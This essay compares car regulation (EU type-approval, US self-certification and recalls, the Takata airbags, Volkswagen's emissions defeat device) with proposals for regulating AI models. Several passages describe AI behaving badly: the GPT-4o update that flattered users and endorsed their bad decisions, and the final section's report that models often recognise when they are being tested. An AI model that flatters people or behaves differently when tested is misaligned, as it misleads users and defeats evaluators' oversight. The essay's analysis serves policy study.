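Recognition is limited, however, because each country chooses which UN Regulations to apply, and the regulations change. The European Union's list of equivalents therefore specifies the version as well as the number. For a car's sound level, for example, the EU accepts Regulation 51 with its third series of amendments. The treaty has also mainly covered systems and parts. Its preamble, as published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's gazette service, states the aim of establishing an international scheme for approving whole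 vehicles.

AI developers would gain a lot from a similar treaty, because a hosted model can go on sale in a hundred countries on the day of its release. But countries can only recognise each other's results if they agree on what to test and how. Recognition also makes every country dependent on the most lenient authority in the group. The European Union can tolerate this partly because the Commission assesses the authorities and any country can challenge an approval. An AI treaty that included mutual recognition without those checks would give developers a strong incentive to seek approval wherever the tests were weakest.

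### Adjusting the burden

Full approval would ruin a company that builds two hundred sports cars a year, so the regulation has lighter rules for vehicles in "small series". For cars, the limit is 1,500 of a type per year across the European Union, or 250 per year in one country under a national approval. Small-series cars must meet fewer requirements and often get more time to meet new ones. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), for instance, gives small manufacturers until July 2028 to fit all their new cars with a system that warns distracted drivers, two years longer than large manufacturers get. A country that receives a national small-series certificate from another country must accept it unless it has reasonable grounds to think the other country's requirements are not equivalent to its own. If it doesn't reply within two months, it is treated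 as having accepted the certificate.

For a single vehicle, such as an unusual import, the owner can apply for individual approval. Officials are not allowed to use destructive tests, such as crash tests, and they rely on whatever information the applicant can provide.

A limit on numbers makes sense for cars because 250 cars can hit far fewer people than 250,000. It makes less sense for AI, because a model with only 250 customers might still run in thousands of copies, and one customer could use it to attack a hospital's computers. A regulator might reasonably excuse a small developer from some paperwork, but a small customer base is a poor reason to skip the tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

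A separate procedure covers new technology that is incompatible with the existing rules. The manufacturer must explain why it is incompatible, describe the safety and environmental implications, and present test results showing protection at least equivalent to that of the rules the car cannot meet. The Commission has to authorise the approval. While it decides, a national authority can issue a provisional approval for its own territory, which other countries may choose to accept. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. If it agrees, it can cap the number of vehicles, but the authorisation must last at least 36 months. It must also start updating the rules so that later manufacturers won't need the exemption.

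Regulators of frontier AI could borrow the idea of a provisional, capped approval that leads to a permanent rule, but the test of equivalence would be hard to apply. A carmaker that replaces mirrors with cameras can compare the driver's view with what the mirrors would have provided, whereas an AI developer has no comparable reference level for, say, a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack. Until regulators set one, nearly every frontier model would need the exemption, and there would be no standard for judging equivalence.

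After sale, the national market surveillance authority must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new motor vehicles registered the previous year, and never fewer than five. In any country that does more than five tests, emissions tests must make up at least 20% of the minimum. A country that registered 2.8 million vehicles would therefore have to carry out at least 70 tests, including 14 on emissions. If the whole European Union registered 15 million, the minimum would be about 375. Testing so few cars can still be useful because a design fault found in one car is present in every car of that design. The authorities must also consider risk and complaints when choosing what to check. The Commission runs its own tests, and it is not allowed to use the technical service that did the original ones.

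When the Commission orders a correction across the Union, it can also fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, provided no member state has already penalised the same infringement. For 100,000 cars the maximum would be €3 billion. To use this formula, an AI law would first have to define what counts as a unit. If each running copy of a model counted, the fine would depend on how heavily the model was being used.

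### Type, variant and version

In everyday speech the Alder is one model of car. The regulation uses three levels, and for passenger cars it defines them as follows.

| Level | What the cars must have in common | Number in the Alder range |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Manufacturer's name; design and assembly of the essential parts of the body structure | 1 |
| Variant | Number of side doors or body style; energy supply, working principle and cylinder layout; number of axles, driven axles and steered axles; stage of completion | 4 (hatchback or estate, petrol or electric) |
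| Version | Maximum laden mass; engine size and power; fuel; maximum number of seats; noise; emission level; CO₂ emissions and energy consumption | At least 6 |

A manufacturer may put the hatchback and the estate in one type, despite their different bodies, if it can show that they share the floor and the main structure in front of the windscreen. The petrol and electric Alders also belong to the same type, although they have almost nothing in common under the bonnet. If another company sold an identical car under its own name as manufacturer, that car would be a different type, because the manufacturer's name is one of the criteria. Each of the two bodies is available with two petrol outputs and one electric motor, which makes six versions. Differences in weight or seating could add more.

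The criteria are the features that matter for identifying a car and for its test results. They exclude paint and upholstery colours. They also exclude software, for which the manufacturer needs other approvals, such as those for cybersecurity and software updates.

The type determines how many certificates the manufacturer needs, but one type can require more than one set of tests, because the number of cars the testers must examine depends on the range of engines, bodies and equipment. The finer levels also limit the consequences of a failure. If the approval becomes invalid for the petrol estate alone, the manufacturer can still sell the other Alders.

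All of this assumes that cars of the same version are alike in every respect the tests depend on. Because steel and rubber vary slightly between batches, cars are never exactly alike, so technical rules specify how far a car may deviate from the approved details. Conformity of production largely means checking that cars stay within those tolerances.

### How many types is one AI model?

Suppose a developer trains a large model, uses its outputs to train a smaller, cheaper one, and sells both under the name Birch. Each comes with one of three system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation, written for general questions, programming or customer service. Each can also have web search, the ability to run code, both or neither. The usual safeguards include a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but vetted security researchers get a version with a weaker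 filter. That makes 2 sizes × 3 prompts × 4 sets of tools × 2 levels of safeguards, or 48 configurations.

The table compares four possible answers to how many types Birch counts as, assuming for illustration that one team takes two weeks to run a full set of tests.

| Basis for a type | Types | Testing time | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | 1 | 2 weeks | The small model has different weights and may behave differently |
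| Weights | 2 | 4 weeks | Tools and safeguards can change the risk without changing the weights |
| Every configuration | 48 | 96 weeks | Customers can still write new prompts or connect new tools |
| Weights, with variants and versions below them | 2 | 8 weeks | An untested combination may be worse than those tested |

Using the product name takes the least work but is the easiest option to abuse. The two Birch models share a name and some training data but have different weights. The small one might refuse dangerous requests less reliably, so the large model's results would be only a rough guide to it. A developer could also keep the name through several generations and present each new model as an update to an approved one.

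Counting by weights is more defensible because almost everything else depends on them, which makes them similar to the criterion of body structure. However, the same weights can present very different risks. Without tools, the large Birch can describe how to break into a computer network. If it can run code and use the internet, it might break in itself. A single approval based on tests without tools would miss this added risk, while one based on tests with every tool might block a harmless customer-service product.

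Treating each configuration as a type would catch these differences, but testing would take 96 weeks, and the developer would probably have replaced Birch before it finished. Testing would also be incomplete, because business customers usually write their own system prompts, which makes the number of configurations unlimited in practice.

A better arrangement would use the vehicle regulation's three levels of type, variant and version. Each set of weights would be a type. Tools and safeguards would define variants, because they change what the model can do and what it will do on request. That gives eight variants for each size. System prompts would define versions. The testers would then concentrate on the most dangerous variants. They could test each size with every tool, once with the weaker filter and once with the standard filter, for four sets of tests in all. If both variants of a size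 passed, the regulator would accept its variants with fewer tools without a full set of tests.

Vehicle regulators sometimes use a worst case in the same way. When a company converts a car for wheelchair users and cannot readily calculate its CO₂ emissions, the authority may let it use the figure for the most energy-demanding car in the original family. This works because engineers know how weight and air resistance affect energy use. Nobody can rank AI configurations as confidently. A model with more tools is usually capable of more harm, but a particular prompt might get past the standard filter and not the weaker one, and an agent that lacks one tool might misuse another to finish its task. The regulator would therefore need to spot-check some of the supposedly safer variants as well.

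System prompts are the hardest to include because there is no natural list of them. The rule about ranges of values could help. The regulator could approve a range of prompts, such as any prompt that doesn't tell the model to ignore its safety instructions, instead of approving each prompt individually. Testers would then write their own prompts within that range and choose among them at random. A customer who went outside the range, or connected a tool that the approval did not cover, would need an extension. The regulator would still have to define the range clearly, which is much harder for prompts than for temperatures.

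Whichever answer a regulator chose, it would need an equivalent of the rule against renaming a rejected car. It would have to judge whether a model had changed enough to matter, and it could not rely on hashes for this because altering a few weights produces a new one. Officials can compare two body structures for the Alder, but for Birch they would have to look at what the developer had changed in training and probably repeat some of the tests.

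### What identical copies make easier

Conformity of production is clearly easier to achieve and check for software than for cars. Ten thousand copies of the Birch weights can be identical, with no tolerances to set and no bad batches. Hash checks can cover every copy automatically, as often as necessary, whereas car inspectors have to take samples and may visit only once every three years.

Testing is also less wasteful for AI models than for cars. A crash test destroys the car, so officials can't use one on an individually approved vehicle. Testers can try thousands of times to make a copy of Birch misbehave, then start again from an unchanged file. They can run many copies at once, and their findings apply to every copy that runs in the same way.

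That last condition needs its own checks. A provider may round the weights to save memory, run them with different software, or send some requests to a cheaper model when its servers are busy. The hash of the approved file would not reveal whether the provider had switched off a filter that runs separately. Conformity of production for AI would therefore have to cover the whole service, including the settings for prompts, tools and safeguards. Providers could record these automatically, but an inspector would need to confirm that the records matched what customers were getting, for example by sending test requests from ordinary accounts.

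Identical copies of a model can also behave differently. Most services choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a dangerous answer the next. Suppose Birch gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. A test with 1,000 such requests would have about a 90% chance of finding no dangerous answers. Testers would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the public service received ten million such requests a day, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers, even if every copy matched the approved file.

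## The American system of self-certification and recall

The Alder's manufacturer could sell the car in the United States without approval from any government. It would certify that the car met the federal safety standards, attach a label saying so to the body and start selling. The regulator would test a few models afterwards, and if one had a safety fault, the manufacturer would have to offer every owner a free repair. This system dates from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 1966.

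### How the 1966 Act works

The Act gave the federal government power to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles and equipment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now uses that power. Under the U.S. Code's *§30111. Standards* (2009), every standard must serve vehicle safety, be practicable and use objective terms. A standard is practicable if manufacturers have the technology to meet it at a bearable cost. The courts later had to define "objective".

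NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026), a handbook for new manufacturers, states that the agency neither issues type-approvals nor certifies vehicles. The agency keeps a basic register of manufacturers, which must send in their details and a description of their products within 30 days of starting production. The manufacturer certifies each vehicle itself. Under *49 USC 30115*, it may not do so if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect. A manufacturer that took reasonable care therefore commits no offence if the certificate turns out to be wrong, but it must still fix the cars.

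Each standard describes a test procedure, which NHTSA follows precisely in its own testing. Manufacturers may certify their vehicles using other tests or calculations. In a 2020 notice, NHTSA confirmed that they need not design a vehicle so that the official test can be performed on it. This lets a company sell an unusual design without waiting for the government to write a new test, but the regulator may then have no ready way to check the company's certificate.

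The agency has run spot tests since 1968, and a single test can lead to a large recall. In September 1969, four officials went to Los Angeles to see a contractor crash a Fiat 850 saloon, according to T2M's *Maintaining Safety Through Regulatory Enforcement*. Their purchasing agent had sent the coupé by mistake, but they had it crashed anyway. The coupé badly failed the standard limiting how far the steering column may move towards the driver. After a year-long investigation, Fiat recalled thousands of cars. An approval authority would have examined the design before sale, whereas the American system found the fault only afterwards, and partly by luck.

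Manufacturers must also recall vehicles that meet every standard but have a safety defect. In the 1970s the courts let NHTSA establish a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* explains that the agency did not have to prove what caused the failures or that anyone had been hurt. Even overloading by owners was no excuse if the manufacturer could have foreseen it.

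Much of the evidence comes from manufacturers. Since the TREAD Act of 2000, they have had to send NHTSA quarterly "early warning" reports covering deaths, injuries, property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and their own field investigations. In the mid-2010s, motorists also sent about 45,000 complaints a year directly to the agency. Once a manufacturer decides that a defect affects safety, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. Penalties can reach $27,168 per violation, and in 2015 Congress raised the limit for a related series of recall violations from $35 million to $105 million.

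### What the courts required

Few Americans wore seat belts around 1970, so NHTSA wanted cars to protect occupants without any action on their part. Its "passive restraint" standard would have required every car built from August 1975 to protect test dummies in all seats in a 30 mph frontal crash, a side impact and a rollover. Manufacturers expected to need airbags to meet it. They challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972).

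The court accepted that the agency had substantial evidence for requiring passive restraints, as a later appeals court noted in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*. But it sent the standard back because the specification for the dummies was so loose that two laboratories could each build a dummy to it, crash identical cars and get different results. The court held that an objective test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion.

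Six years later, truck manufacturers and operators challenged a braking standard before the Ninth Circuit in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978). NHTSA had first proposed requiring trucks to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet. It relaxed the limit four times, finally to 293 feet, but most manufacturers still needed stronger front brakes and a new electronic antilock system to meet it. The electronics often failed in service. One haulage company found that 65% of the antilock devices it checked on its trailers were malfunctioning, and General Motors found 59% not working in its own check. Without working antilock, the stronger brakes could make a truck jackknife or pull to one side.

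NHTSA had tested only three tractor-trailers with the new equipment. The court ruled that the agency had to make reasonably sure its rules did not make the roads more dangerous, and struck down the stopping-distance requirement. It also criticised the road surface specified for the test. The surface's grip could be measured objectively, but the test was still not practicable, because the grip changed with time and wear and a manufacturer could not be certain of passing the government's test without building in a large margin.

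The third case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the withdrawal of a rule. NHTSA had reissued the passive restraint requirement in 1977 but cancelled it in 1981, under President Reagan. Manufacturers planned to comply mostly with automatic seat belts that owners could detach, and the agency thought many owners would detach them. The Supreme Court found the cancellation arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. A regulator therefore needs good reasons to abandon a safety rule as well as to adopt one.

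In 1984 the government responded with a rule that would make passive restraints compulsory in stages unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat belt laws by April 1989. Manufacturers campaigned for belt laws, hoping to avoid the requirement, and many states passed them. According to Mashaw and Harfst, belt use rose from about 14% in 1983 to nearly 80% two decades later. Ford fitted airbags, newspapers reported on drivers who walked away from serious crashes, and customers began to ask for airbags.

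### Did recalls replace standards?

Mashaw and Harfst have argued since the 1980s that the courts changed how NHTSA regulated. Congress had meant the agency to force manufacturers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have offered, and had added the recall power almost as an afterthought. But NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases about its rules decided between 1968 and 1978, while it won several important cases about defects. By the mid-1980s, they argued, it had largely given up ambitious standards and turned to recalls.

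Coglianese (2013), in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese*, questioned this account because NHTSA issued slightly more new rules after its 1972 defeats than before them, an average of 56 a year from 1973 to 1976. Proposals dropped sharply only after October 1974, when Congress banned the ignition interlock, a device drivers hated because it stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Coglianese also found that NHTSA had won completely in 61% of the 23 court challenges to its safety rules since 1967, and that the recalls it initiated did not surge after it lost cases over rules or won cases over defects. He thought a shrinking budget, weaker public support and the natural end of an initial burst of rule-making were better explanations.

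Mashaw and Harfst replied in 2017 that counting rules does not show what they did. Both sides cite the same NHTSA cost study. Coglianese used it to argue that safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car in 1968–78 and $760 in 1991–2001, at constant prices, which does not look like a retreat. Mashaw and Harfst pointed out that nearly all the increase came from airbags and better side protection, both upgrades to standards that existed by 1974. When NHTSA became more active again after 2002, it mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting, such as electronic stability control.

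Their figures on recalls are harder to dispute. Manufacturers recalled an average of 6.6 million vehicles a year for defects from 1966 to 1985, and 15.35 million a year over the next three decades. That rise of 132% was about twice the growth in registered vehicles. But manufacturers started many of these recalls themselves, and the share that followed an NHTSA investigation fell to 38% in 2011–15. The agency did set less ambitious standards, and recalls did increase, but Coglianese's timeline makes it doubtful that the courts were the main cause. The public's reaction to the interlock probably mattered at least as much.

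Nobody has shown that recall is a good substitute for standards, which matters for AI because legislators sometimes treat it as a cheap one. Mashaw and Harfst cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes that attributed only 130, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved poor maintenance. They put the direct cost of recalls at about $2.1 billion a year for 2002–15, assuming that owners brought in every recalled vehicle. One econometric study estimated that recalling a model cut its accidents by about 10%, but critics doubted that it had controlled for other causes. NHTSA has never calculated the benefits of the recall programme as a whole.

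NHTSA's workload has continued to grow. Manufacturers announced 1,073 recalls in 2024, covering more than 35 million vehicles and items of equipment, and Ford alone announced more than 150 in 2025. During the first five months of 2025, NHTSA's staff fell from about 770 to about 555 as the Trump administration encouraged federal employees to leave. That left roughly one employee for every two recalls announced in 2024, and many of the staff work on other problems, such as drunk driving. Self-certification needs fewer officials than type-approval, but it depends heavily on them because nobody else checks the manufacturers' certificates on the government's behalf.

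### Whether the system saved lives

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, estimated that safety technology saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, including 27,621 in 2012. The calculation starts with the people who died and works backwards to estimate how many more would have died without the technologies. It relies on earlier studies that estimated how much each technology reduced the risk of death by comparing crashes of vehicles built just before and just after manufacturers introduced it. Kahane illustrates the method with 1,000 drivers who would have died in head-on crashes with other vehicles in cars with 1960 technology.

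| Technology added | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 |
| Steering column that absorbs energy | 12.1% | 879 |
| Lap-and-shoulder belt, worn | 42% | 510 |
| Frontal airbag | 25.3% | 381 |

In practice only the last figure is known. If the national crash records contain 381 such deaths in cars with all three technologies, the model divides by the proportion of deaths remaining after each step to get the 1,000 that would have occurred without them, so the technologies saved 619 lives. Kahane repeated this calculation for every relevant type of crash, seat and technology.

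Over the same period, deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile travelled. Kahane attributed a 56% fall in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% fall to everything else, such as safer roads, less drunk driving and better emergency care. Multiplying the remaining risks (0.44 × 0.43) gives about 19% of the original risk.

Not all of the 613,501 lives saved can be credited to the 1966 Act. The total includes lives saved by equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, and by seat belts, which state laws did much to get people to wear. Mashaw and Harfst examined an earlier version of the estimate and found that manufacturers had introduced all eighteen car technologies covered by standards before the relevant standard took effect, and that fourteen were already in at least half of new cars by then. Without any regulation, these technologies would still have saved lives,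 but probably fewer and later, because a standard also applies to the cheapest cars and the most reluctant manufacturers.

Kahane's method also assumes that the same crashes would have happened in less safe cars. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, challenged that assumption in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that people who feel better protected drive faster or less carefully, because a crash is likely to harm them less. He estimated how death rates varied with income, alcohol, speed and other factors from 1947 to 1965, and used the results to predict the rates for 1966–72 without regulation. The actual death rate was close to his prediction. Fewer car occupants died than he predicted, but more pedestrians did, so he concluded that faster or less careful driving had offset the benefit and shifted some of the risk to other people.

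Leon Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman had counted motorcyclists with pedestrians while motorcycling was growing quickly, and had included vehicles that the standards did not cover. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that Peltzman's result depended on the form of the equation. With other reasonable forms, the same data implied that regulation had saved thousands of lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, who studied state seat belt laws in 2003, found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others, although the laws saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

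Peltzman's mechanism is most believable for equipment that drivers can feel working. In a Munich study in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and their drivers drove more aggressively. Drivers don't notice a collapsible steering column, so it is unlikely to encourage them to speed. The evidence suggests that drivers offset some of the safety gains, but far from all. A similar effect is plausible for AI, since people may check a model's work less carefully once a regulator has certified it.

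### The Takata airbags

An airbag inflator burns a chemical propellant to fill the bag within a few hundredths of a second. Takata, a Japanese supplier, used ammonium nitrate, which was cheap but broke down after years of heat and humidity. The damaged propellant could burn too fast, burst its metal container and throw fragments into the driver's face and neck.

One of these inflators burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. Honda's first American recall, in November 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. A teenager in Oklahoma died the following May, when the airbag in her Honda burst in a minor collision. For several years the companies blamed manufacturing errors in particular batches and recalled only the cars they thought were affected. The recalls eventually grew to about 67 million airbags in the United States, in cars from nineteen manufacturers,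 and the inflators have killed 28 people there. Takata, which had also given carmakers false test data, agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion.

Repairs were slow partly because no factory could quickly make tens of millions of replacement inflators. NHTSA prioritized the oldest cars and those in the hottest, most humid states. Some owners received a new inflator with the same propellant and had to return for another because the first replacement was safe for only a few years. Other owners never responded, or had sold the car to someone who did not know about the recall. Federal law does not stop a used-car dealer from selling a car with an unrepaired defect.

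About 75% of recalled vehicles are usually repaired, according to Mashaw and Harfst. The Takata recalls, which covered 67 million airbags, did better than that rate, which would have left nearly 17 million of them in use. But in May 2024, more than fifteen years after the first Takata recall, Nissan had to tell the owners of about 84,000 older cars to stop driving them until they had a new airbag. In laboratory tests, inflators from some early-2000s Hondas burst up to half the time.

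Type-approval would probably not have prevented this. European and Japanese authorities approved cars with the same inflators, because crash tests use new cars and these airbags worked when they were new. Better evidence from cars on the road and honest reporting of test failures by the supplier would have helped more. Both would matter for AI models, whose worst faults may also appear only after release.

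### AI developers as their own certifiers

Several leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework typically lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which each would need stronger safeguards. Before a release, the developer tests the model, decides whether it has reached any of those levels and usually publishes a summary of the results.

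Carmakers and AI developers both certify their own products, but carmakers do so against standards that they cannot change, which NHTSA wrote after public consultation and a court can review. An AI developer writes the standard, chooses the tests, judges the results and can revise the standard later. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

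Letting developers write the standards has an advantage at this stage, because they know more about their models than officials do and detailed government rules could be out of date within a year. California, New York and Illinois have therefore passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks but leave much of the content to them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the Californian law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Singer and colleagues expect that evidence to inform later policies.

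American car regulation partly supports this order of events. Many of the first federal standards, in 1967, were based on existing industry standards, and NHTSA later tightened or extended them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that the system Congress designed can support both safety and innovation as technology changes. But carmakers had to meet binding standards from the start. Verifying a framework can only establish that an AI developer did what it promised, and a developer that keeps a weak promise can still release a dangerous model.

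Regulators would find it difficult to write binding AI standards that met the *Chrysler* court's test of objectivity. Suppose a standard prohibited models that give a novice "significant help" with a biological weapon. Two panels of biologists could disagree about the same answers, and the court ruled out standards that depend on such subjective judgement. A limit on how many of 10,000 prohibited requests a model may answer would be much more objective, if the standard specified the requests, the settings and the method of grading. But it might measure the danger less well, because one complete answer could do more harm than a hundred vague ones. An AI statute could sensibly require statistically repeatable results and allow expert judgement under a fixed procedure, instead of copying the word "objective" from the 1966 Act.

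*Paccar* shows the risk of requiring a safeguard before anyone knows how it performs in use. A compulsory filter on an AI model might pass its test but block so much legitimate medical or security work that customers switch to a model without one, much as some truck operators disconnected the warning signals for their antilock brakes. A regulator could reduce this risk by trying a safeguard in a few services before requiring it in all of them.

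### What a recall could mean for a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it far faster than any carmaker can repair its cars. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it so flattering that it endorsed users' bad decisions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users did not have to do anything, whereas car owners can ignore a recall letter and keep driving a faulty car.

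The slow part was recognising the fault. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and although some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly wrong, it went ahead with the release because its other results were good. A legal duty to recall would therefore add more by forcing reluctant developers to act than by speeding up withdrawals that already take a day. It would also add more if it came with something like early-warning reports, so that a regulator could see complaints and incidents accumulating. Developers of hosted models can find such patterns more easily than carmakers because they can search records of what their models did, within the limits of their privacy promises.

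Withdrawing a model quickly can also cause harm, and could be dangerous if a hospital or an electricity company depends on it. A recalled car usually stays with its owner until the repair, but every business that depends on a withdrawn model loses it at once. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the old one for paying customers within days. A regulator would also need milder remedies, such as switching off one tool, restoring an earlier version or setting a deadline. None of these would undo what the model had already done, such as giving someone instructions for a weapon.

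Officials would also need to define a defect. The American rule, which counts a more than trivial number of failures as a defect, suits a brake that either works or does not. But every language model fails sometimes, and Birch's rate of one dangerous answer in 10,000 came to 1,000 a day. In 1988, NHTSA lost a case in which it tried to make General Motors recall cars whose rear wheels tended to lock under braking. It could not identify a faulty part, and the cars were no worse than comparable models. The court held that a weakness common to the whole industry called for a new standard, not a recall. On that reasoning, a regulator could recall an AI model whose safeguards failed far more often than those of its competitors or than its developer had stated. If all models can be tricked in much the same way, the problem would require a new standard instead.

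A developer cannot effectively recall published weights, because it cannot get the downloaded copies back. It can only publish a corrected version, warn people and ask large hosting companies to stop offering the old one. Takata's remaining airbags were mostly in the cars of people who had not heard about the danger or had not found time for the repair, and nearly all of them would have preferred a safe airbag. But the people least likely to delete a dangerous model are those who want it for the behaviour that prompted the recall.

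Self-certification is a reasonable risk for cars because a manufacturer that certifies wrongly can be made to repair most of the affected cars. The same argument works fairly well for a hosted model, as long as nobody steals the weights, but it fails for published weights because the developer cannot recall them after a mistaken certification. A government that adopted the American system for hosted models would still have good reason to require an independent examination before a developer published the weights of a potentially dangerous model.

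## Volkswagen's emissions software and AI models that recognise tests

A test before release is useful only if the product behaves in the test as it will in use. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the exhaust controls fully only during the test. The cars passed government approval in both Europe and the United States, which requires a certificate before sale for exhaust emissions, though not for crash safety. AI developers and government testers now report that models often recognise tests too, which raises a similar doubt about the results.

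### A test that never varied

For an emissions test, a technician drives the car onto a dynamometer, a set of rollers that resist the wheels much as road and air would. The technician follows a line on a screen that gives the speed for every second, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main American test, FTP-75, involves about 31 minutes of driving over 11 miles. The European test of the time lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km. It ran the same gentle urban sequence four times, then a faster stretch.

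Fixing the driving pattern let regulators compare any two cars, and let manufacturers repeat the test themselves before submitting a car. The *Chrysler* court had demanded much the same of crash tests. But the pattern was public, and hardly anyone drives that way on a road. The steering wheel also barely moves during the half hour on the rollers. Cars already measured their speed, running time and steering angle for other purposes, so Volkswagen could recognise the test without adding a sensor.

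Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Carmakers can remove NOx with a trap that needs regular bursts of extra fuel to clear it, or by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that somebody has to refill. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a diesel for stricter American limits in 2006 and realised that they could not meet the NOx limit with a car that enough customers would want. Instead, they wrote software to recognise the published driving cycles. The car met the limit in test mode but emitted up to 40 times as much NOx in road mode. American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device", meaning anything that bypasses or disables a required emission control.

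Around 2012, parts failed in some of the cars, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, and they added a check of the steering angle. They installed this version in cars already on the road, as an update that supposedly improved durability and emissions. A regulator who orders a correction therefore has to test the corrected product too, under conditions the manufacturer has not chosen.

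### Three cars on the road

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had already found European diesels emitting four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. This led the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, to commission West Virginia University to take similar measurements in the United States (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The university had proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

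The team put portable instruments in three diesels and drove them over five Californian routes, including a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road and the centres of three cities. The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, tested two of the cars on its own rollers. Thompson and colleagues identified the cars only by letter, but they were two Volkswagens and a BMW. The American limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

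| Car | NOx treatment | Road emissions, as a multiple of the limit | Laboratory emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap | 15 to 35 | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea injection | 5 to 20 | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Urea injection | At or below 1, except about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it had in the laboratory. The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit, although they stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

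Thompson and colleagues had ruled out several innocent explanations. The cars had covered fewer than 15,000 miles and showed no fault codes, and the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than cold ones. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit in most ordinary driving. But the researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Such measurements can show that a product behaves differently in use, but they can't establish why on their own.

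### Eighteen months of questions

After the results came out in spring 2014, the Californian regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions about them. For more than 18 months, according to the Department of Justice, employees supplied test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. The regulators then made clear they would not certify the 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that the cars contained defeat devices, with a second set of engine settings for certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recorded.

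The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, covering about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. A second notice in November concerned 3.0-litre cars that emitted up to nine times the limit, and the American total reached about 590,000. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency approved the first modification in January 2017, rejected one for manual Passats that September, and was still approving modifications in July 2018, almost three years after the first notice.

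In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. With earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the total came to $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each affected car in the United States. Volkswagen had put the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide, and the affair has cost it more than €32 billion so far, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

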